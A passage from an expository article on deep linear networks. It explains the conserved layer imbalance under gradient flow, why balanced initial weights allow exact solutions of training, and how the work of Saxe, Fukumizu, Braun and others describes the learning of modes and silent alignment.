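# Balanced initialisation in deep linear networks and what it explains about training

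## Deep linear networks and what a balanced start is

A deep linear network is a neural network with no activation functions. It multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so at any depth it computes a linear map that a single matrix could represent. Researchers study the deep version because it has many of the training difficulties of ordinary networks. Its error can remain almost flat for a long time and then fall abruptly, extra layers change how fast it learns, and the starting weights affect the rest of training. Yet its equations are simple enough to solve in special cases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) places it among the solvable models of deep learning and compares the role of such models with that of the harmonic oscillator in physics.

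The weights a deep linear network has when training starts are called its initialisation. Roughly, two adjacent layers are balanced when the weights into the hidden units between them are as strong as the weights out of those units, in every direction in the space of those units. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves any difference in strength exactly, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced.

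### The model and its loss

Let $N$ be the number of weight matrices. The network is the map

$$x \mapsto W_N W_{N-1}\cdots W_1 x, \qquad W_j \in \mathbb{R}^{d_j\times d_{j-1}},$$

where $d_0$ is the number of inputs, $d_N$ the number of outputs, and the numbers in between are the widths of the hidden layers. The product $W = W_N\cdots W_1$ is the end-to-end matrix. The network's predictions, and therefore its loss, depend on the weights only through $W$.

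Suppose there are $m$ training examples, with the inputs as columns of a matrix $X$ and the desired outputs as columns of $Y$. The squared loss is $\frac{1}{2m}\|WX-Y\|_F^2$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A common preprocessing step, whitening, transforms the inputs so that $\frac1m XX^\top$ is the identity. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, expand the square for whitened inputs and obtain

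$$\frac{1}{2m}\|WX-Y\|_F^2 = \tfrac12\|W-\Phi\|_F^2 + c, \qquad \Phi = \tfrac1m YX^\top .$$

The constant $c$ is the error of the best linear map, so training cannot reduce it. The rest of the loss is the squared distance from $W$ to a fixed target matrix $\Phi$.

The singular value decomposition splits this target into independent pieces called modes. The decomposition is $\Phi = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and $S$ has non-negative numbers $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Mode $i$ maps one input direction, the $i$th column of $V$, to one output direction, the $i$th column of $U$, and scales it by the strength $s_i$. The target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, for instance, has two modes, one that triples the first input coordinate and one that leaves the second unchanged.

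Gradient descent changes every weight matrix by a small step against the gradient of the loss. As the step size goes to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth curve, and the rule becomes a differential equation called gradient flow:

$$\dot W_j = (W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top\,(\Phi - W)\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top ,$$

with the dot for the time derivative and empty products read as the identity. The middle factor is the remaining error. The outer factors are all the other layers, which is why the equation is nonlinear although the network is linear. If the other layers are tiny, layer $j$ barely moves, however large the error.

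### A landscape without bad valleys

The loss is convex as a function of $W$ but not as a function of the separate layers. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a short proof. When all weights are zero and $N\ge2$, the gradient vanishes, because each layer's gradient contains another layer as a factor. If the loss were convex in the layers, this point would be a global minimum, but it is not one unless the best map is zero. For example, with two layers of one weight each, the loss $\frac12(1-ab)^2$ is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but $\frac12$ at their midpoint, the origin.

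A non-convex function can have local minima above its lowest value, where gradient descent can stop. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) showed that linear networks with two weight matrices have no such minima. Their global minimum is unique as an end-to-end matrix but not as a pair of factors, because if $A$ and $B$ give the right product, so do $AC$ and $C^{-1}B$ for any invertible $C$. Every other critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction.

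For whitened inputs, the end-to-end matrix at each saddle contains some modes of the target at full strength and none of the others, and the loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the absent modes. The target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ therefore has critical points at four loss values: 5 with neither mode learned, 4.5 with only the weak one, 0.5 with only the strong one, and 0 with both. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives the general count as $2^{d_N}$ loss values when the target's strengths are distinct and non-zero, no two sets of modes give the same loss, and no layer is narrower than the output.

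Extending the result to deeper networks took much longer. Baldi, in *Linear Learning*, argued informally that one can multiply together the matrices on each side of the narrowest layer, leaving a two-matrix network. A non-global local minimum of the deep network would then also be one for the two-matrix network, which has none. This argument is incomplete because a small change in a product does not always correspond to a small change in its factors. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved for any depth and any widths that every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The proof requires mild conditions on the data, namely full-rank data matrices, no more outputs than inputs, and distinct eigenvalues in one covariance matrix.

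Kawaguchi also found that with two weight matrices, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. With three or more, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles. The scalar case again shows why. Near the origin, the two-layer loss $\frac12(s-ab)^2$ is approximately $\frac12s^2 - sab$, whose Hessian has eigenvalues $s$ and $-s$. The three-layer loss $\frac12(s-abc)^2$ is approximately $\frac12s^2-sabc$ there. Its only non-constant term is cubic, so the Hessian at the origin is zero and the loss is flat to second order.

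Flatness slows training. If $s=1$ and all weights start at 0.01, each weight in the two-layer network grows under gradient flow at a rate close to its own size and reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time. In the three-layer network, the growth rate is close to the square of the weight, and reaching 0.5 takes about 98 units.

Wendin and Altafini's survey includes a proof that gradient flow on this loss always converges to some critical point. Together with Kawaguchi's theorem, this shows where training can end, but not how long it takes. Baldi had already warned that the many saddles could cause problems for a simple gradient method, and Baldi and Hornik thought that getting stuck was possible but unlikely in practice. A 2018 result by Ohad Shamir, cited by Arora, Golowich and colleagues, gave a stronger reason for doubt. For some networks with a single weight per layer, the number of gradient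 steps needed grows exponentially with depth for nearly all random starts, even though these networks have no bad local minima.

Arora, Golowich and colleagues concluded that proofs based on the loss landscape alone cannot establish convergence for three or more layers, since the usual argument requires downward curvature at every saddle. They instead studied the paths that training takes. Only the landscape near those paths matters, and the paths may cover a very small part of the weight space. Because a path depends on where it starts, this approach shifts attention from the shape of the loss to the choice of initial weights.

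### The imbalance that gradient flow conserves

For each pair of adjacent layers, the imbalance is the matrix

$$D_j = W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} - W_jW_j^\top .$$

The matrix is symmetric, with one row and one column for each hidden unit between the two layers. Its $i$-th diagonal entry is the sum of squared weights leaving hidden unit $i$ minus the sum of squared weights entering it. Its $(i,j)$ off-diagonal entry is the inner product of the outgoing weight vectors of units $i$ and $j$ minus the inner product of their incoming weight vectors.

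Gradient flow keeps $D_j$ constant. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, sketch the derivation for any depth and a general loss, and it needs only the equation of motion. Write $E$ for the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, which for squared loss on whitened data is $\Phi-W$. Multiplying the velocity of layer $j+1$ from the left by $W_{j+1}^\top$ gives

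$$W_{j+1}^\top\dot W_{j+1} = (W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top E\,(W_j\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiplying the velocity of layer $j$ from the right by $W_j^\top$ gives the same expression. Hence

$$W_{j+1}^\top\dot W_{j+1} = \dot W_jW_j^\top .$$

If we add to each side its own transpose, the product rule makes the left side the time derivative of $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$ and the right side that of $W_jW_j^\top$. Since these derivatives are always equal, the difference between the two matrices never changes. The error $E$ has dropped out, so this law holds for any data and however well training is going.

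The law follows from the freedom that Baldi and Hornik noticed in the factors. One can scale up a layer and scale down its neighbour without changing the end-to-end matrix, so the loss is constant along such exchanges and its gradient has no component along them. Gradient flow therefore cannot strengthen one layer while weakening its neighbour; it can only strengthen both or weaken both. Wendin and Altafini count up to $\frac12d(d+1)$ conserved quantities for each hidden layer of width $d$, or up to 5,050 for a layer of 100 units. The law is exact only for gradient flow, since a step of finite size $\eta$ changes the imbalance by an amount of order $\eta^2$.

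A network is balanced if $D_j=0$ for every pair of neighbours. Then $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$, so the two layers have the same non-zero singular values, and one can choose their singular vectors so that the output directions of layer $j$ are the input directions of layer $j+1$. The non-zero singular values of each layer are therefore the $N$-th roots of those of $W$. If $D_j$ is a number $\lambda$ times the identity, the pair is $\lambda$-balanced.

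With two layers of one weight each, the law fits in a plane. Call the first weight $a$ and the second $b$, and let the target be a single number $s$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, wrote the flow, up to a time constant, as

$$\dot a = b\,(s-ab),\qquad \dot b = a\,(s-ab),$$

and observed that the difference of the squares stays fixed. Here the imbalance is $b^2-a^2$. Each trajectory runs along a hyperbola on which $b^2-a^2$ is constant, until it reaches the curve $ab=s$, where the loss is zero. If the imbalance is zero, the hyperbola degenerates into two straight lines. Along $a=b$ the flow leads from near the origin to the solution $(\sqrt s,\sqrt s)$. Along $a=-b$, with $s$ positive, it leads into the saddle at the origin.

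The starting imbalance affects both the solution and the time taken. Let $s=1$ and compare the starts $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.005,\,2)$. Both have the product $u=ab=0.01$, so they compute the same function and have the same loss. The balanced one ends at $(1,1)$. The unbalanced one ends near $(0.49,\,2.06)$, with the second weight almost where it began and the first having done nearly all the moving. Their speeds differ too, since

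$$\dot u=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=\sqrt{(b^2-a^2)^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

The unbalanced network initially learns about 200 times faster. Saxe and colleagues later solved such equations in full for special initial weights.

### Balanced, orthogonal and decoupled starts

Three properties of a start are easy to confuse, partly because the simplest examples have all of them at once.

Balance is a relation between neighbouring layers. Orthogonality is a property of an individual layer whose matrix has perpendicular rows or columns of equal length, so a square orthogonal layer stretches every direction equally. Decoupling is a relation between the network and the data. In a decoupled start, the first layer's input directions match the target's input directions, each layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions, and the last layer's output directions match the target's output directions.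 Each mode then passes through the network separately and evolves independently, like the pair $(a,b)$ above.

Two-layer networks with 2 by 2 matrices show that these properties come apart. Let the target be $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, let $I$ be the identity, and let $J$ be the quarter-turn

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Imbalance | Orthogonal layers | Balanced | Decoupled |
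|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1J$ | $0.1I$ | $0$ | yes | yes | no |
| $0.1J$ | $0.2I$ | $0.03I$ | yes | no | no |
| $\mathrm{diag}(0.2,0.1)\,J$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0.2,0.1)$ | $0$ | no | yes | no |
| $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,0.2)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0.3,0.1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0.08,-0.03)$ | no | no | yes |
| $0.1I$ | $0.1I$ | $0$ | yes | yes | yes |

Square orthogonal layers with equal scales are always balanced, because $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$ and $W_jW_j^\top$ are both the same multiple of the identity. With unequal scales they are $\lambda$-balanced, as in the second row, where $\lambda=0.03$. Layers that are not square can be unbalanced even with equal scales. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output, and the input connects only to the first hidden unit and the output only to the second, both with weight 1. The weight column and the weight row each have unit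 length, but the imbalance is $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1)$.

Balanced layers need not be orthogonal, as the third row shows. They can stretch different directions by different amounts, as long as the stretching matches between neighbouring layers. Neither property requires any match with the target. In the first row, the network sends the first input coordinate to the second output, while the target sends it to the first output, so the two modes interact during training.

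Whether a start is decoupled depends on the target as well as the weights. If we replace the target by $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)\,J$, the start in the first row becomes decoupled and the one in the last row stops being so. This dependence limits the practical use of decoupled starts. Saxe and colleagues build them from the singular value decomposition of the target, which means solving the regression problem before training begins. They used these starts to make the equations solvable, and proposed random orthogonal matrices for actual training. A balanced start can be built without knowing the target. Arora, Golowich and colleagues draw a random end-to-end matrix and divide it evenly among the layers.

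Gradient flow preserves balance and decoupling. It does not generally preserve orthogonality, because a layer that starts by stretching all directions equally has to stretch some of them more if the target's modes differ in strength. Wendin and Altafini show that training can also destroy the matching of neighbouring layers' singular vectors when the layers are neither balanced nor decoupled. A balanced network keeps its layers matched throughout training, and every balanced trajectory converges to a decoupled critical point.

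### Why small random weights are nearly balanced

Practitioners seldom balance the initial weights on purpose. They usually draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and a small standard deviation $\sigma$. Two matrices drawn this way are almost never exactly balanced, but their imbalance is small in absolute terms because it is quadratic in the weights, so dividing every weight by 10 divides the imbalance by 100.

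Arora, Golowich and colleagues turned this into a probability. They call the weights $\delta$-balanced if no $D_j$ has a Frobenius norm above $\delta$. If the widest layer, input and output included, has $d_{\max}$ units, independent Gaussian weights are $\delta$-balanced with probability at least

$$1-\frac{10\,N\sigma^4d_{\max}^3}{\delta^2}.$$

For three matrices of size 100 by 100, with $\sigma=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.7 that the imbalance stays within $\delta$. Halving $\sigma$ divides the failure term by 16 and raises the guarantee to 0.98. The bound is conservative, since a direct calculation for matrices of this size gives a typical imbalance norm near $1420\,\sigma^2$, or about 0.0014 at $\sigma=0.001$, well under $\delta$.

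Relative to the weights, however, the same start is not balanced. The typical norm of $W_jW_j^\top$ is about $1410\,\sigma^2$, nearly the same as the norm of the imbalance, and shrinking $\sigma$ shrinks both in proportion. The network becomes nearly balanced relative to its weights only through training. Cohen and Razin explain that the weights grow while the imbalance stays the same, so the imbalance becomes a shrinking fraction of them. Arora, Golowich and colleagues tracked both quantities in a three-matrix network started at $\sigma=0.001$ and found that approximate balance persisted throughout training.

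Wendin and Altafini show that if the imbalance has norm at most $\delta$, corresponding singular values of neighbouring layers differ by at most $\delta$ divided by their sum. With $\delta=0.0014$ and singular values near 1, they differ by at most 0.0007. The constraint on directions is weaker. Singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up closely for modes whose strengths are well separated, but two modes of nearly equal strength can stay mixed with each other, and a small imbalance barely constrains the directions of modes that the network has not yet learned.

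Making $\sigma$ even smaller would bring the network closer to balance, but would also start it closer to the saddle at the origin. In the three-layer scalar example, the climb to 0.5 takes about 98 units of time when starting at 0.01 and about 998 when starting at 0.001.

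## Exact solutions from special starting points, 1998 to 2014

A balanced start led to the first exact solution of training in a linear network. Fukumizu (1998) derived it in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* while trying to explain overtraining, in which the error on new data starts to rise partway through training while the training error keeps falling. Many practitioners reported this, but an analysis based on standard statistical theory predicted only a small effect. That theory fails when a network has more hidden units than the target needs, and Fukumizu analysed this case for linear networks with two weight matrices.

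### Fukumizu's equation for balanced layers

For whitened inputs and $N=2$, gradient flow is

$$\dot W_1 = W_2^\top(\Phi-W_2W_1),\qquad \dot W_2=(\Phi-W_2W_1)W_1^\top ,$$

and both equations are cubic in the weights. Fukumizu stacked the two layers into one tall matrix $R$, with $W_1^\top$ on top and $W_2$ below. In a balanced network $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ stay equal, so each is half of $R^\top R$, and the two equations merge:

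$$\dot R = GR-\tfrac12RR^\top R,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0&\Phi^\top\\ \Phi&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $P=RR^\top$ then obeys

$$\dot P = GP+PG-P^2 .$$

This is a matrix Riccati equation, meaning that its right-hand side is quadratic in the unknown matrix. Such equations are solvable because a change of variables makes them linear. If a single number obeys $\dot p=2sp-p^2$, for example, its reciprocal $q=1/p$ obeys $\dot q=1-2sq$. The matrix version has the solution

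$$P(t)=e^{Gt}R_0\Big[I+\tfrac12R_0^\top\big(e^{Gt}G^{-1}e^{Gt}-G^{-1}\big)R_0\Big]^{-1}R_0^\top e^{Gt},$$

where $R_0$ holds the starting weights. One block of $P$ is the end-to-end matrix $W_2W_1$. The diagonal blocks, $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$, describe how the hidden layer represents inputs and outputs. The formula requires as many outputs as inputs, a hidden layer no wider than either, and starting layers of full rank.

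Fukumizu used the solution to find the cause of overtraining. Noise in the training data adds spurious modes to the target matrix, whose strengths shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples. By the end of training, surplus hidden units fit the strongest of these modes. At an intermediate stage they fit them only partly, so the network has a lower error on new data than at the end. In simulations with 5 inputs, 3 hidden units, 5 outputs and 100 examples, Fukumizu (1999, *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system*) found clear overtraining whenever the true map had rank below 3, with stronger overtraining at lower ranks.

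The 1999 paper also argues that the balance condition does not restrict the possible starting points, because it only removes redundancy in how two factors make up one product. This is true of the function the network computes at the start, since every end-to-end matrix whose rank is at most the width of the hidden layer has a balanced factorisation. But the condition does restrict the path training can take, because starting weights with the same product can follow different paths, as the pairs $(0.1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.005,\,2)$ showed.

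### Splitting the network into modes

Fukumizu's formula contains an inverse that mixes all the modes, so it is hard to tell from the formula when the network learns each one. Saxe and colleagues instead restricted the starting weights, which let them derive a separate learning curve for each mode.

They first rotate the weights into the target's own coordinates. With $\Phi=USV^\top$, they write $W_1=\bar W_1V^\top$ and $W_2=U\bar W_2$. Column $i$ of $\bar W_1$ is a vector $\mathbf a_i$ containing the weights from input mode $i$ to all the hidden units. Row $i$ of $\bar W_2$ is a vector $\mathbf b_i$ containing the weights from the hidden units to output mode $i$. Up to a constant, the loss becomes

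$$\tfrac12\sum_i(s_i-\mathbf a_i\cdot\mathbf b_i)^2+\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j}(\mathbf a_i\cdot\mathbf b_j)^2 ,$$

and gradient flow on the first layer becomes

$$\tau\,\dot{\mathbf a}_i=(s_i-\mathbf a_i\cdot\mathbf b_i)\,\mathbf b_i-\sum_{j\ne i}(\mathbf a_i\cdot\mathbf b_j)\,\mathbf b_j ,$$

with the same equation for $\mathbf b_i$ after exchanging the letters. The time constant $\tau$ is the reciprocal of the learning rate, so $t$ counts steps of gradient descent.

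Saxe and colleagues call the first term cooperation. While a mode is too weak, $\mathbf a_i$ and $\mathbf b_i$ each grow in the direction of the other, becoming longer and more nearly parallel. They call the sum competition, because it pushes $\mathbf a_i$ away from the outgoing vectors of every other mode until it is perpendicular to them. A narrow hidden layer cannot represent every mode, so with three modes and two hidden units, the trained network keeps the two strongest and omits the third.

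The competition terms make the equations hard to solve in general. They vanish in a decoupled start, which has the form

$$W_1=QD_1V^\top,\qquad W_2=UD_2Q^\top$$

with $D_1$ and $D_2$ diagonal and $Q$ any orthogonal matrix. Each mode then has its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to all the others, and keeps it throughout training. All that remains of $\mathbf a_i$ and $\mathbf b_i$ is two lengths, the scalars $a$ and $b$ that move along hyperbolas of constant $b^2-a^2$.

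### The learning curve of one mode

If the two lengths start equal, they stay equal. The learned strength $u=ab$ then obeys

$$\tau\,\dot u=2u(s-u).$$

Biologists know this as the logistic equation of population growth. Separating the variables gives the time that $u$ takes to climb from $u_0$ to $u_f$,

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\left(\ln\frac{u_f}{s-u_f}-\ln\frac{u_0}{s-u_0}\right),$$

and solving for $u_f$ gives the whole curve,

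$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

For small $u_0$ this is a sigmoid, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near $s$.

If the target is $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and both modes start at 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final strength at about $1.33\tau$ and the weak one at about $3.45\tau$. When the strong mode is 90% learned, at $1.70\tau$, the weak one has only reached 0.03. The loss starts at almost 5 and falls steeply to about 0.45 by $2\tau$, just below its value of 0.5 at the saddle where the network has learned only the strong mode. The loss then plateaus until the weak mode rises.

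Learning time is therefore roughly proportional to $1/s$, with a logarithmic correction for the starting strength, so modes with larger $s$ are learned sooner. This ordering requires depth, because in a network with a single weight matrix every mode obeys $\tau\dot u=s-u$ and, starting from zero, reaches half its final strength at $0.69\tau$ regardless of $s$.

### Any number of layers

The same reduction works at any depth. In a decoupled start each mode has one strength $a_j$ per layer, and the loss for that mode is $\frac12(s-a_1a_2\cdots a_N)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $a_j$ contains the product of all the other strengths, so if every layer starts with the same strength $a$,

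$$\tau\,\dot a=a^{N-1}(s-u),\qquad u=a^N .$$

The chain rule gives $\dot u=Na^{N-1}\dot a$. Substituting and writing $a$ as $u^{1/N}$ gives

$$\tau\,\dot u=N\,u^{2-2/N}(s-u).$$

At $N=2$ this is the logistic equation. Greater depth raises the power of $u$ towards 2, which makes the curve flatter at first and its later rise steeper. With $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, a three-layer network takes about $9.1\tau$ to learn half the mode, compared with $3.45\tau$ for a two-layer network.

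The factor $N$ in front has the opposite effect. In very deep networks the equation approaches $\tau\dot u=Nu^2(s-u)$, with the solution

$$t=\frac{\tau}{N}\left[\frac1{s^2}\ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)}+\frac1{su_0}-\frac1{su_f}\right].$$

For a fixed learning rate, this time goes to zero as $N$ grows. Gradient descent cannot achieve this in practice because its steps are finite, and steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss make training unstable. Saxe and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, now often called the sharpness, along the path of equal strengths. It peaks at the solution, where it equals $Ns^{2-2/N}$, so the best step size shrinks like $1/(Ns^2)$ in deep networks.

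This shrinkage cancels the factor $N$. If the step is a fraction $c$ of the reciprocal of the sharpness, a two-layer network needs

$$\frac1c\ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)}$$

steps, and an infinitely deep one needs $\frac1c\left(\frac s{u_0}-\frac s{u_f}\right)$ more. The delay is finite, but it can be large. With $s=1$ and $c=0.01$, learning half of a mode from $u_0=0.001$ takes about 690 steps at two layers and about 100,500 in the infinite limit. From $u_0=0.1$ the figures are about 220 and 1,020. Saxe and colleagues concluded that fast training of deep networks depends on starting with large mode strengths.

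The delay stays finite largely because their comparison holds the end-to-end strength $u_0$ fixed as the depth grows. At 99 layers, $u_0=0.001$ means a strength of about 0.93 in every layer. If every layer started at 0.1 instead, $u_0$ would be $10^{-99}$ and the delay would be enormous. The finite delay is therefore compatible with the exponential slowdown that Shamir proved for some random starts.

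Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They trained linear networks at fifteen depths, from 2 to 99 weight matrices, with hidden layers of 1,000 units and decoupled starts with $u_0=0.001$. At each depth they tried twenty learning rates between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest steps. The number of steps levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell in proportion to $1/N$. The step counts do not include the extra computation that each step takes in a deeper network.

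In the same paper, random orthogonal layers also gave learning times independent of depth, without any knowledge of the task.

### What each assumption contributes

When the inputs are whitened, the target matrix is the only structure in the data. Without whitening, the inputs vary more along some directions than others, and these directions usually differ from the target's, which mixes its modes. Saxe and colleagues could relax the whitening assumption when the two sets of directions coincide. If the inputs have variance $d$ along a mode's input direction, and $s$ now stands for the correlation between input and output along that mode, the equal-strength equation becomes $\tau\dot u=2u(s-du)$. The mode then levels off at $s/d$, but its early growth rate still depends only on $s$.

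Alignment with the target removes the competition terms and reduces the matrix equations to a few scalar equations for each mode. It is the most restrictive assumption because it requires knowing the solution before training.

When a mode has the same strength in every layer, one scalar describes it instead of $N$. Saxe and colleagues also solved the two-layer case with unequal strengths, using hyperbolic functions to track the position along each hyperbola. The learning time is still of order $\tau/s$ if the two strengths differ only slightly.

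Decoupled starts with equal strengths are balanced, so Fukumizu's formula covers them when its conditions on rank and width hold. A decoupled start with $a\ne b$ has a non-zero imbalance, so the step that merges Fukumizu's two equations fails. The layers $W_1=0.1J$ and $W_2=0.1I$, where $J$ is the quarter-turn, are balanced but not decoupled for the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, so the Riccati solution describes their training but the scalar equations do not. Unlike Fukumizu's method, the approach of Saxe and colleagues has a version for three or more layers.

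### Random starts and silent alignment

Ordinary training starts from random weights, which are neither decoupled nor exactly balanced. To test whether this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks with 32 hidden units from small random weights. The data consisted of 32 orthogonal input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree, so that some modes were much stronger than others. The strengths of the seven modes they plotted followed the predicted sigmoids closely. Where learning lagged behind the predictions, they attributed the delay to competition between modes.

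Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, explained this agreement. Consider a two-layer network with one output, whitened inputs and the target $s\beta^\top$, where $\beta$ is a unit vector. Let $\mathbf b$ be the outgoing weights and $\mathbf z=W_1\beta$ the incoming weights along the target direction. While all weights are small, the error is nearly constant and the flow is approximately

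$$\dot{\mathbf z}=s\,\mathbf b,\qquad \dot{\mathbf b}=s\,\mathbf z .$$

The sum $\mathbf z+\mathbf b$ grows like $e^{st}$, the difference $\mathbf z-\mathbf b$ decays like $e^{-st}$, and the rest of $W_1$ hardly changes. After a few multiples of $1/s$, the incoming and outgoing vectors are almost identical. This is the decoupled start with equal strengths that Saxe and colleagues had assumed.

The alignment time, of order $1/s$, does not depend on the scale $\sigma$ of the initial weights. The loss starts to fall only after a time of order $\frac1s\ln(s/\sigma^2)$, so with small enough weights alignment finishes first. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the loss barely changes while it happens. With $s=1$, the difference shrinks relative to the sum by a factor of about 55 in the first two units of time, while a mode starting at 0.001 grows only to 0.05.

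They also found the effect in a two-layer network with a simple nonlinearity, trained on 1,000 whitened images of zeros and ones. Alignment was complete at a training time of about 50, and the loss began to change at about 300.

The separation has limits. When there are several modes, all of them align before any is learned only if

$$\frac1{s_{\min}}\ll\frac1{s_{\max}}\ln\frac{s_{\max}}{u_0}.$$

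If the strengths run from 10 down to 0.1, this requires $u_0$ to be far below $e^{-100}$. With three or more layers, alignment time and learning time both grow like $\sigma^{-(N-2)}$, so smaller weights do not make alignment faster relative to learning. In simulations of a three-matrix network, Atanasov and colleagues still saw alignment come first at each scale they tried. Unwhitened data cause a more basic problem, because the first layer initially aligns with $\Sigma\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, and must turn towards $\beta$ while the loss is falling.

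### Balanced starts unrelated to the task

Silent alignment is an approximation for small weights. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) used Fukumizu's equation to obtain exact results for initial weights of any scale. They rewrote its solution in terms of the singular vectors of the task and of the initial network, extended it to unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, and removed the growing exponentials that had made it numerically unstable. The initial network need not be aligned with the task, but it must be balanced and have full rank, and a further condition excludes some exactly opposed starts. The inputs must still be white.

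A special case shows what misalignment does. Let $W_1=AV^\top$ and $W_2=UA^\top$ for any invertible matrix $A$, and let $M=A^\top A$. The end-to-end matrix is then $UMV^\top$. The diagonal entries of $M$ are the learned mode strengths, and its off-diagonal entries are connections from one mode's input to another's output. With time in units of $\tau$, the solution is

$$M(t)=\Big[e^{-St}M(0)^{-1}e^{-St}+(I-e^{-2St})S^{-1}\Big]^{-1}.$$

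When the mode strengths are 3 and 1, and $M$ starts with 0.001 on the diagonal and 0.0005 off it, the modes are heavily mixed. The off-diagonal entry grows a hundredfold, to about 0.054 at $1.45\tau$, before disappearing. The strong mode still reaches half strength at $1.33\tau$, as in a decoupled start, while the weak mode does so at $3.60\tau$ instead of $3.45\tau$, a delay of 4%. The sigmoids remain good approximations even though the modes were not well separated in the sense of silent alignment.

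Braun and colleagues found that when training starts from small random weights, the wrong connection stays near zero throughout. With initial weights of intermediate size, it rises to a visible peak before the modes are fully learned. If two modes have equal strength, the peak comes when they are about half learned. With large balanced initial weights, there is no peak and the learning curves are close to exponential.

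Before Braun and colleagues' work, researchers usually linked fast exponential learning curves to the lazy regime, in which the hidden representation barely changes, and slow stepwise curves to the rich regime, in which it takes on the structure of the task. Braun and colleagues compared three initialisations on a task that links living things to their features. Networks with small random weights learned in steps and ended with a task-specific representation, while networks with large random weights learned exponentially and ended without one. Networks with large balanced weights also learned exponentially but still ended with the task-specific representation. Balance guarantees this because the end-to-end matrix of a balanced two-layer network determines $W_1^\top W_1$, so every such network that reaches $\Phi$ has $W_1^\top W_1=VSV^\top$, however large its initial weights were.

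Balance can hinder retraining. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode of strength $s$, and the task then changes its sign. The network's strength $u$ in that mode obeys $\tau\dot u=2u(-s-u)$. Under exact gradient flow, $u$ decays towards zero but never crosses it, so the network converges to the saddle at the origin. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, learning slowed for a long time before numerical noise pushed the network off this path. A single-layer network relearned the same task without difficulty.

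Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, later extended the Riccati solution to $\lambda$-balanced starts.

### Exact solutions for representations

In July 2026, *How are linear representations learned?* by Yang, Saxe and Latham solved a related model for a different quantity, the geometry of the hidden layer. Their examples have two binary properties, such as shape and colour. In the hidden layer, one direction leads from circle to square among the red objects, and another does so among the blue ones. They call the cosine of the angle between these directions "abstraction", and it is 1 when the network represents shape in the same way for both colours. When abstraction is high, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden activity) fitted on red objects works better on blue ones.

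Yang and colleagues do not assume balance. They take the output layer to be at its optimum for the current hidden layer at every moment, as if it learned infinitely fast, with a penalty $1/\gamma$ on the size of its weights. Only the hidden layer then needs an equation of its own. A symmetry assumption about the two properties plays the part of the decoupled start, because it gives the inputs, the targets and the initial hidden layer a common set of modes. If mode $m$ has strength $x_m$ in the similarities between inputs, $y_m$ in those between targets and $q_m$ in those between hidden activities, then

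$$\dot q_m=\frac{2\gamma\,x_m\,y_m\,q_m}{(1+\gamma q_m)^2}.$$

Growth is exponential while $q_m$ is small and slows as it becomes large. Two modes determine the abstraction of shape. One separates squares from circles, and the other, the interaction mode, separates red squares and blue circles from the remaining objects. Let $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ be the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, in the inputs and in the targets. At the end of training, abstraction equals

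$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}}{1+\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}} .$$

With $\rho_x=0.5$ and $\rho_y=0.08$, for example, it ends at two thirds. If either ratio is zero, it ends at 1. This final value does not depend on the starting weights, provided that both modes start above zero. The starting weights do affect the path, and Yang and colleagues show that their scale controls the highest abstraction the network reaches during training.

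## How balance reduces a deep network to one equation, 2018

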